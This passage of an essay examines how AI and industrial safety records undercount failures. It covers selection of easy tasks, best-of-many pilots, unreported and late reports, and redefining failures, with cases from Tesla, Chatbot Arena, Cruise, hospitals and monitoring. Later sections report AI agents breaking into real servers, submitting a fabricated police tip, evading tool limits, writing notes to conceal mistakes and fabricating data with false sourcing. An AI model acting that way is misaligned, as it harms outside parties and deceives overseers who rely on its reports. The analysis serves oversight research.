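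Advisory Board (2018), a health care research firm, reported that under CMS's proposal, transplant centers would still have to monitor outcomes, and heart programs would still have to perform a minimum number of transplants. A minimum makes it harder for a center to protect its record by doing very few transplants, though the center can still meet it with its easiest cases.

### Highway miles and city miles

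Tesla's crash statistics have the same problem, though no dispatcher is involved. Its cars offer two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steer and brake but require the driver to keep watching the road. For years Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes with and without Autopilot. Goodall (2024) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that until November 2022 drivers used these systems almost exclusively on freeways. Crashes are much rarer there than on city streets, so Autopilot would have looked safe even if it had added nothing to the driver's own skill.

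In 2025, Tesla executives claimed that cars using the company's systems were ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters (2026) found that the claim combined Full Self-Driving (FSD) with Autopilot, and that Autopilot's highway miles had improved the figure. In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation, and its claim fell to seven times safer. It also began to publish separate results for highways and other roads.

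Much better data come from the *Article 39* dashboard, which Tesla prepared to win approval for FSD in Europe. It covers North American driving from January to October 2025 and counts a crash as major if it set off an airbag or a similar restraint. The manual driving figures are for Teslas with modern safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major crashes per million miles | Manual major crashes per million miles |
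|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Adding everything together, cars using FSD had 0.200 major crashes per million miles and manually driven Teslas had 0.507, which makes FSD look about 2.5 times safer. But FSD did more of its driving on highways. If it had kept its own crash rate on each type of road but driven the manual mix, its overall rate would have been

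0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 ≈ 0.262

That reduces the advantage to about 1.9 times, which is still large. Tesla deserves some credit for publishing the numbers that make the correction possible.

The correction probably doesn't go far enough, because some highway miles are harder than others. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that these could affect when drivers choose to use FSD. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that FSD gets the "easy miles", and gives the example of reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. All of this would make FSD look safer than it is, but there is no good way to tell from the published data by how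 much. (The FSD figures also include a human who can take over, so they describe the car and driver together.)

The road mix also changes over time, which can make a system look worse. Highways accounted for 73% of FSD miles in early 2024 and 62% in late 2025. If FSD's crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level throughout, that shift alone would have raised its overall rate by about 19%.

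Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that the share of non-highway miles in Tesla's safety reports kept rising, from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. By the same method, this shift would add around 7% to the overall crash rate. It can't explain everything in Motorhead's figures, because crashes with airbags deployed also rose by 160% on highways. Without matching mileage, though, we can't tell how much of that increase came from more driving. The US road safety regulator doesn't require companies to report mileage. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) asked it to start collecting mileage and road type.

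A safety record that isn't adjusted for driving difficulty penalizes a developer whose customers trust its system with harder driving. A developer that needed a low overall crash rate to win more autonomy would have a reason to keep its cars on easier roads, such as highways. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, avoids much of this problem by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusting for the types of road they use.

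### When starting with easy work is sensible

Drivers produced that mix of miles through millions of separate decisions, and no one at Tesla assigned it. A driver who takes over at a confusing junction is doing what the manual asks. A company that starts a new agent on simple tasks is also behaving well. A safety test that encouraged people to give an unproven system the most dangerous work first would be strange.

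Whether a record made up almost entirely of easy tasks is good evidence depends on which tasks the company then stops reviewing. If the billing company ends review for easy tasks only, the reviewer has 80% fewer proposals to read, and the unreviewed tasks produce just 0.8 of the 4.8 failures expected per 1,000. That trade is well worth making, and the easy-task record is the right evidence for it. Weber and Taneja's correction rate helps match the record to the unreviewed tasks because it covers one skill at a time. It wouldn't help much if someone defined the skill as "billing changes", which includes both easy and hard tasks.

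A company may send hard tasks to people during a test out of caution or to keep the agent's record clean. The two motives can look identical at the time, but they usually lead to different behavior afterwards. A cautious company keeps sending complicated refunds to people after the review ends. If hard tasks make up 2% of the agent's work during the test and 20% a month later, caution is a poor explanation. A company also looks suspicious if it stops assigning hard tasks just after the agent's second failure. An outsider needs a list of the tasks that went to people to check for either pattern, and a record of the agent's own work doesn't include those tasks. The company could also assign some tasks at random, but it would then be giving the agent work that nobody thinks it is ready for.

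Tesla's robotaxi launch in Austin in June 2025 falls somewhere in between. Former employees told Reuters that the company spent months filming a limited zone and labeling its stop lights and road signs. The data-labeling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on making it go smoothly. This isn't improper, and it presumably made the passengers safer. Waymo also maps a city in detail before it starts driving there.

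Elon Musk had promoted Tesla's system as one that didn't need detailed local maps, but four former employees believed the preparation in Austin was making the system look more capable than it was. A good record in Austin would be decent evidence that Tesla can run robotaxis in places it has prepared as thoroughly, but weak evidence about cities where it hasn't done so.

### Five pilots and one certificate

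An organization can also leave the work in each trial alone and choose which trial to show. Suppose five departments of the billing company each run the 1,000-task test, with the normal mix of work and an honest record. Each has about a 14% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.1425)^5 ≈ 0.54

With twenty pilots, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. The company can then present a pilot that passed as its safety record, without hiding any of that pilot's failures or choosing easy tasks for it.

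The five pilots together cover 5,000 tasks, in which this agent should make about 24 errors. If all five are reported and the limit rises in proportion, from 2 failures to 10, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of passing.

Five copies of the same software share the same weaknesses, so real pilots would not be fully independent, and the extra pilots would probably help less than the formula suggests. But differences between departments can help the company, because the pilot in the department with the easiest work is the most likely to pass. By choosing the best trial, the company may also be choosing the easiest tasks without knowing it.

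A company with only one department can get the same effect by starting over. It abandons the test at the third failure, makes a small change to the agent's instructions and resets the count to zero. If these changes make no difference, the agent will on average pass on about its seventh attempt, after about 4,100 tasks. At 1,000 tasks every six months, that takes around two years, so a company that can run pilots side by side has a strong reason to do so. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day could pass within a week.

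Some threshold rules restart the count automatically. If a rule considers only the latest 1,000 tasks, old failures drop out of the record as new tasks come in. This makes sense because old failures may not reflect how an agent performs after it has improved. But it also gives an agent that hasn't improved many chances to pass by luck. Over 5,000 tasks, the five separate runs of 1,000 alone give this agent a 54% chance of passing at least once, and the overlapping runs raise that chance further.

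### Twenty-seven private models

The clearest evidence of AI developers choosing among trials comes from a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and a high score is valuable publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

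Each score depends partly on luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. To see how much, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

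The scores of the identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. If a company entered 27 identical models with that margin, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. In one of the paper's simulations, a company with weaker models overtakes a stronger rival by picking the highest-scoring of several models while the rival submits only one.

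Arena's *Our Response* disputes much of this. Its main objection is to a simulation in which private testing raises a score by 100 points, since that number depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had simply assumed. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. It also points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

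The point about the margin of error doesn't help Arena much, because luck within that margin is what a company gains by entering many copies and keeping the best. But Arena is right that this luck doesn't carry over to new votes, and that a company choosing the best of several different versions is using a benchmark for its proper purpose, if the best version on the leaderboard is also the best elsewhere. Singh and colleagues have some evidence that it may not be. When they trained a model on data from Arena, its win rate more than doubled on a test designed to resemble Arena, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena replies that an AI judge scores that test, so the results don't show what human voters would prefer.

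Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, companies may still test multiple private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version partway through. However, a model tested privately now gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its public release. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it won't stop the test or withhold the score.

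If the billing company used Arena's solution, any pilot that passed would be followed by a second test. The agent would do another 1,000 tasks under review, and if it had passed the first time by luck, it would fail the second test 86% of the time. The supervisor wouldn't need to know how many pilots the company had run. The second test would take another six months of review, though, and it wouldn't help if the team sorted the queue again. Outsiders also wouldn't learn about the failed pilots, which might have been the best guide to where the agent goes wrong.

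### Trucking companies with a new name

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) keeps safety records on the American trucking and bus companies it registers. Some owners with a bad record start over by closing the company and registering a new one with the same vehicles, drivers and habits. Doing this to evade the regulator is illegal, and the FMCSA calls such firms chameleon carriers.

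GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, found that FMCSA didn't know how many reincarnated carriers there were. It didn't have the staff to find out, which would have meant investigating tens of thousands of new applicants a year and then completing a legal process for some of the suspects. It vetted only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of roughly 66,000 annual applicants, according to Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers*.

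GAO wrote a program to search for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an older company with a reason to disappear, such as a history of safety violations. It found 1,136 suspected, but not proven, chameleon carriers in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies* reports that GAO linked chameleon carriers to 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries between 2005 and 2010.

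In 2009 GAO examined 20 bus companies that were probably old ones under new names, and not all of them had tried hard to hide it. One in California, operating out of a retail store, had the previous company's brochures and business cards on the counter. Regulators had ordered that previous company off the road over an unpaid fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. All 20 had registered before FMCSA had a dedicated way to catch such companies. It began checking bus applicants against known violators only in 2008. After GAO's 2012 report, Congress asked FMCSA to explain how it would screen applicants by risk, and the agency responded with *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013).

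An AI developer can change its product's identity more easily than a trucking company can change its own, and usually for better reasons, because a new version really is a different system. It would be unfair to hold failures against an agent after the developer has replaced the model that made them. But an update big enough to make the old failures irrelevant also makes the old successes irrelevant. Suppose the billing agent has 3 failures after 700 tasks and the developer installs a new model. The company can fairly restart the count at zero or continue from 700 tasks and 3 failures, but not keep the 697 successes and drop the 3 failures.

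## Failures that are never reported

A company that keeps restarting its test still has records of the old failures. Other failures are never recorded, and a team can underreport this way without anyone deciding to lie.

Suppose the billing agent splits a refund across the wrong tax periods, the reviewer approves it, and a customer pays too much. Five things have to happen before an outside supervisor can count the mistake against the agent.

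| Step | What has to happen | How the failure can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone sees that the invoice is wrong | The customer pays without checking |
| Recognized | Someone realizes that the agent caused it and that it counts as a failure | A support clerk takes it for a typing error and refunds it |
| Written down | Someone enters it in the log | The form takes 20 minutes and the team is busy |
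| Passed up | The person who keeps the official count hears about it | The team leader decides to mention it after the test |
| Sent outside | The supervisor receives it | The legal department decides that the rules don't require it |

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a failure reaches the supervisor with probability 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59. The supervisor then hears of 2.8 failures on average instead of 4.8, and the agent's chance of passing rises from 14% to 46%. If the team hides half the failures, the chance is about 57%, the same as when the team was too rushed to find half of them.

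### Ignorance, habit, fear and intent

A support clerk may refund a customer without realizing that the agent made the mistake. Another may know about the mistake but not log it because nobody on the team logs anything under $10. A third may want to log it but decide not to because they expect the manager to be angry. A fourth may leave it out so that the agent will pass its review.

The log looks the same in every case. But where ignorance and habit are the main causes, the reporting rate (the share of countable failures that enter the record) should stay fairly steady, and a supervisor who knows it can correct for it:

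actual failures ≈ recorded failures / reporting rate

If half of failures are reported, a record of 2 failures suggests that about 4 occurred. This is a rough estimate because the numbers are so small, but it is much better than assuming that only 2 occurred.

Fear and intent make this correction unreliable because they get stronger as the team approaches its limit. Suppose the team reports 80% of failures in the first half of the test and 20% in the second. The average is still 50%, but the log will show about 1.9 failures in the first 500 tasks and 0.5 in the last 500, as if the agent had started failing a quarter as often. Weber and Taneja's rule for promoting agents uses a falling correction rate as a sign of learning, so this drop in reporting could count toward promotion.

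### Hospitals that missed half the harm

To measure a reporting rate, an investigator needs a second count that doesn't come from the people who do the reporting. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had one for hospitals. For a 2022 report, its reviewers had examined the medical records of hospitalized Medicare patients and identified cases where care had harmed them. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, HHS OIG checked whether the hospitals had recorded those events in incident reports or any other surveillance system.

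The hospitals had missed 49% of the harm events. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, so about 23% of all harm events (0.49 × 0.46) were missed because staff didn't recognize them. For other missed events, staff said that capturing that kind of event wasn't standard practice. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after even fewer.

A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examines whether hospitals reported 94 captured events to an outside body. Hospitals reported 5 of the 15 events (33%) that federal or state rules required them to report, and voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 (9%). A legal duty to report seems to help, though events that trigger one are probably also more serious.

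If hospitals notice reportable events about as often as other events, only about 17% (0.51 × 0.33) of the events that should have reached a regulator did. That estimate may be too low, because serious events are harder to overlook. The 33% also comes from only fifteen events, so the true share of captured, reportable events that hospitals report could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%.

These studies are good evidence that a record can omit half or more of what it should contain, even in a heavily regulated industry with trained staff, but poor evidence that rewards for a clean record are the cause. Hospitals have reasons to keep their reported events low, including lawsuits and a Medicare program that cuts payments to those with the worst rates of certain complications. But the investigators didn't compare hospitals that had a lot to lose with hospitals that had little. Staff mostly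 gave ignorance and habit as their reasons for not reporting, although someone who had hidden an event out of fear would be unlikely to admit it to a federal inspector.

### Injuries on building sites and railways

In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti came closer to measuring the effect of pressure by studying 38 contractors on one large construction project in the northwestern United States. American employers must log serious workplace injuries under rules set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The project's owner also ran a single insurance program that paid workers' medical claims, which gave the researchers an injury count separate from the contractors' own logs.

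The contractors' logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. The insurance claims revealed another 10.90 per 100 that belonged in the logs and weren't there, so the overall reporting rate was

3.11 / (3.11 + 10.90) ≈ 22%

The researchers also surveyed 1,390 of the workers about their company's safety climate, meaning how seriously they thought the company took safety in practice. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% for companies with a good one.

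Suppose two contractors both have the overall rate of 14 injuries per 100 workers, but the first has a good safety climate and the second a poor one. At those reporting rates, the first would log about 7.4 injuries per 100 workers and the second about 2.7. A supervisor who gave more freedom to contractors with cleaner logs would favor the second, even though its workers think it cares less about safety.

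The study shows that some companies underreport more than others, so we can't assume that underreporting leaves safety rankings unchanged. It doesn't prove that pressure caused the difference. A company that neglects safety may also neglect its paperwork, and a safety climate survey measures attitudes rather than bonuses or threats.

In 2011 the Rail Safety and Standards Board published an independent review of how Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway tracks, and its contractors had reported injuries to their workers. The review estimated that over five years they had not reported 500 to 600 injuries that the law required them to report. It attributed this to real and perceived pressure, and in some cases fear, among staff and contractors. Safety targets and league tables, which managers had introduced to reduce injuries, had contributed to that pressure.

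Contractors had an extra reason to keep quiet, because they depended on Network Rail for future work. A developer whose agent is on trial at the billing company is in a similar position. The developer may be the first to notice from the technical logs that the agent has made a mistake, and it would have to tell the customer who is deciding whether to keep the agent.

### Monitors that go offline

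People can also keep failures out of the record by not measuring when failures are likely. American air pollution rules depend on monitors that state and local governments run, and an area that exceeds the federal limits faces costly restrictions. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for monitors that stopped collecting data just when local officials expected bad air.

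Their test uses the public alerts that governments issue when they forecast high pollution. If a monitor goes offline only for ordinary reasons such as maintenance, it should do so about as often on alert days as on other days. The researchers began with a monitor in Jersey City that had drawn suspicion by shutting down during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behavior in at least 14 metropolitan areas.

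This is stronger evidence of intent than the hospital or construction studies offer, because ignorance can't explain why a monitor goes offline on days when its operator has just predicted a bad reading. But it is still a statistical pattern, so it doesn't show who switched a monitor off or why. It also appeared in a minority of places, so most governments with the same incentive seem to have left their monitors running.

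A safety record can omit failures without anyone falsifying a reading. For example, a billing company could schedule maintenance on its error-detection software for the last week of the tax year, when complicated refunds pile up. The log would contain no false entries and no failures from that week. An auditor would have to check when the software was running as well as what it found.

### Cruise

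Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors, left a failure out of a written report that it had already recognized and recorded on video. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her more than 20 feet.

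*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes how Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA in a video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems cut off that part. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but it did not correct the omission in the written report or in a further report ten days after the crash.

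On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The department said that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, but Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the department the whole video. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. In November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine as part of a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors still bring the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

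Cruise admitted to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. But it also handed over the video on the first day, which a company carrying out a careful cover-up doesn't usually do. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees already knew about the dragging when they met regulators and had planned to rely on the video to show it. The firm also described Cruise as preoccupied with correcting news coverage that blamed its car for the initial collision. Cruise seems to have acted out of a mixture of fear and intent. The case shows that a regulator can have evidence of a failure that the official report omits.

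The two federal penalties came to $2 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so fines of that size could hardly have deterred anyone. Losing the permits was a far larger penalty, but it isn't clear from the case how much of that loss came from the crash and how much from the misleading account of it, because California gave both as reasons. The answer matters to future developers because Cruise had little to lose by keeping quiet if California would have suspended the permits anyway, but a great deal to lose if the state would have accepted a prompt and full account.

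### Tesla's late reports

Tesla has been under federal audit over late crash reports. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. They generally have one or five days to report after learning of a crash, depending on its type. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), which opened the audit on August 19, 2025, covers an estimated 2.6 million vehicles. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla had submitted many reports "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault.

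In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated September 25, 2025, NHTSA listed about 120 late reports and asked Tesla to explain each one. The agency had also received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that Tesla never reported, and it asked for a list of any such cases. In a revised letter on October 10, NHTSA dropped the request for a list and asked how Tesla handles complaints that its own data don't confirm. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, and whether the company had finished searching its older data for missed crashes.

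Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. No outcome of the audit appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the fault explains all the delays or whether any reports are still missing.

A late report can distort a decision as much as a missing one. Suppose every failure of the billing agent takes three months to reach the log. When the six-month test ends, the log contains only the failures from the first three months, which average 2.4, and the agent has a 57% chance of passing. If it passes, the company dismisses the reviewer before the remaining failures appear in the log.

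The order's deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash, so a carmaker with poor data collection can report one months after it happened and still comply. Such a rule gives companies a reason not to learn of crashes quickly. NHTSA's request for the date Tesla first received notice of each crash is therefore central to the audit.

By the same logic, a company that looks hard for crashes can appear worse than one that doesn't. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) attributes to Tesla about 85% of the reports carmakers have filed under the driver-assistance part of the order. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's systems probably drive more miles than anyone else's. Tesla's cars also send data back to the company, so it may learn of crashes that a rival would never hear about.

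Lambert found that Tesla redacts the crash description as confidential business information in 99.9% of the reports it does file, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. NHTSA can read the full reports, but journalists have to match the remaining details, such as the city, vehicle and time, with local news stories to work out which crash a report describes.

### AI companies that only checked some of the work

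Most of what outsiders know about unreported failures by AI agents comes from companies' own disclosures in 2026. Laws differ on what counts as an AI incident, but several of these disclosures describe events that the company itself considered serious and had at first overlooked.

Some failures go unreported because developers monitor only part of what their models do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a gap in its monitoring of models during evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to *Deviant Machines*, a monitor at OpenAI that covered 20% of samples took six weeks to catch instances of a model writing notes about concealing mistakes.

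Checking a random fifth of the work is a reasonable way to find problems that recur. The monitor has an 89% chance of seeing a failure at least once if it happens ten times, but only a 20% chance if it happens once. Treating the sampled count as a full count is dangerous. A 20% check of the billing agent's 1,000 tasks would find about one failure on average, and the agent would have a 93% chance of staying within its limit of 2 failures. Even if the limit were scaled down to match the sample, allowing no failures in 200 tasks, this agent would still pass 38% of the time.

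People also have to act on what monitors find. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, so overwork is a likely explanation for the dismissals. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use.

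In OpenAI's most serious case of the year, warning signs were detected but not escalated effectively. *Deviant Machines* recounts that an internal team saw agents misbehaving in late May, but its warning didn't lead to an adequate response. Between July 10 and 12, agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but didn't rate it urgent enough to alert on-call staff. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day. It later acknowledged that weaknesses in responding to early warnings had contributed.

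### A scan that missed one incident in four

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which the models had broken into real systems. They were supposed to be working in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. According to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, two of the three affected companies hadn't noticed the break-ins.

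In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent to search the files because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

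The fourth incident therefore took about seven months to come to light, longer than the billing company's entire test. The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has overlooked similar incidents, although using one AI model to check another has its own weaknesses. A different set of monitors that Anthropic tested on the incidents missed the worst one, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

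Anthropic changed both its count of the incidents and its explanation for them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been biased toward believing this despite plenty of contrary evidence, and that they had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. A supervisor recording a model's failures might reasonably have left the incidents out under the first explanation, but would have to include them under the second.

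### A false tip to the police

Nineteen days after Anthropic published the results of its wider search, it found another kind of failure. On July 18 at 11:27 p.m., its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder, writing that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. It had invented this, and the website didn't even include a description. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, and police learned of it on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). (A note in Anthropic's own report gives October 8, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out.)

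The failure went unnoticed for 72 days, and the people it affected didn't learn of it for at least another nine. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, and that the police found it in their website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The spam filter prevented any harm to the murder investigation, but it also removed the most likely way for anyone outside Anthropic to discover the failure.

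Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also disclosed cases in which its models had exploited a software flaw, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. It judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

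Anthropic said that Claude had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. It attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, and has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

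The September search and the September 28 discovery don't contradict each other, because Anthropic had been looking for incidents at least as severe as the break-ins. It therefore can't conclude much from that search about how many false statements its agents have made.

### Disclosure and motive

None of these undercounts happened during a test that would have given an agent more autonomy, so they don't show how a threshold rule would affect reporting. Ignorance and overload seem to explain them better than fear or intent to conceal. Anthropic and OpenAI published failures that embarrassed them, and Anthropic revised its own account in a way that made its models look worse.

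But outsiders mostly see the failures that companies choose to disclose. To them, a company that finds an incident and keeps quiet looks the same as one that has had no incident. Bot Mutiny cites a report by The Verge that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it about the story. Google may have had good reason to think the episode didn't merit an announcement, but the public would not have known about it without the newspaper.

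Disclosures also rarely include a denominator. The exception in the record that *Deviant Machines* examines is a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the 8% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's four break-ins and one false police tip can't be converted into a rate at all without knowing how many comparable tasks its agents did and how thoroughly anyone checked them.

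### When the agent writes the log

An agent may also misstate its own results before any person has a chance to report them. *Deviant Machines* describes an OpenAI model that failed to obtain some county earnings data, supplied nine values anyway and wrote that it had copied them from a chart. During the training of another OpenAI model, instances put instructions to conceal mistakes into the summaries they used to continue long tasks, and often followed those instructions. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and mislabeling transcripts, though these don't show how often such failures happen. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four break-ins. The billing company's agent writes a short account of each completed refund, and the team counts failures by reading those accounts. If the agent writes that a refund succeeded when it didn't, the log will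 be wrong even if every person in the reporting chain is honest.

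## Changing what counts as a failure

Reclassification means changing or stretching a definition so that an event no longer counts as a failure. It can produce a clean record even when the log is complete and truthful, because the event is left out of the total used to decide whether the agent gains autonomy.

### Four ways to shrink the count

The billing company counts as a failure every proposal that would have billed customers wrongly, even if the reviewer catches it. This table shows four ways it could narrow that definition. The shares are invented, and the expected count starts from the usual 4.8 failures per 1,000 tasks.

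| Change | Failures that stop counting | Share removed | Expected count | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 4.8 | 14% |
| Raise the severity threshold | Errors under $10 | 50% | 2.4 | 57% |
| Exclude a setting | Errors in the last weeks of the tax year | 25% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Blame an outside cause | Errors that began with wrong data from a customer | 33% | 3.2 | 38% |
| Ignore corrected failures | Errors the reviewer catches | 60% | 1.9 | 70% |

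Each change can be defended. A $3 error is trivial, the end of the tax year is unusual, and an agent can't know that a customer typed the wrong address. But if the company made all four changes, and each removed its share of the counted failures independently of the others, the expected count would fall to about 0.5 and the agent would have a 99% chance of passing.

The company can get this effect under its existing definition by interpreting it more leniently, one event at a time. For example, it might decide that a tax table was ambiguous and the agent's reading was defensible. This is harder to spot than a new rule, and the people doing it may be sincere, like the hospital staff who didn't regard many of the events they missed as harm.

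### Failures that a reviewer catches

Ignoring corrected failures has the biggest effect in the table, cutting the expected count to 4.8 × 0.4 = 1.92. The reviewer catches the other failures before they affect customers, so 1.92 is the right number for judging how well billing works while the reviewer is there. But the company is deciding whether to remove the reviewer. Without the reviewer, all 4.8 expected failures would reach customers, two and a half times the rate in the record.

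Under this definition, a better reviewer also makes the agent look safer. A reviewer who caught 90% of failures would leave an expected count of 0.48, and the agent would have a 99% chance of passing. The company would therefore be most likely to dismiss the reviewer who caught the largest share of failures.

### California's disengagement reports

A test driver plays the same role for a driverless car as the reviewer does for the billing agent. For years, California required companies testing these cars to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving. The requirement ended when a company moved from testing to commercial deployment.

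The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a company to report a switch out of automated mode (a "disengagement") only if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Each January the company filed a report for the year to the end of November. It listed the miles each car had driven in automated mode, the circumstances of each disengagement, and whether the car or a person had ended automated mode.

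The second half of that definition left companies a lot of leeway. Suppose a test driver brakes for a cyclist. The car might have braked on its own half a second later, or it might not have seen the cyclist at all. The company has to decide afterwards whether safe operation "required" the driver to step in, and it has an interest in answering no.

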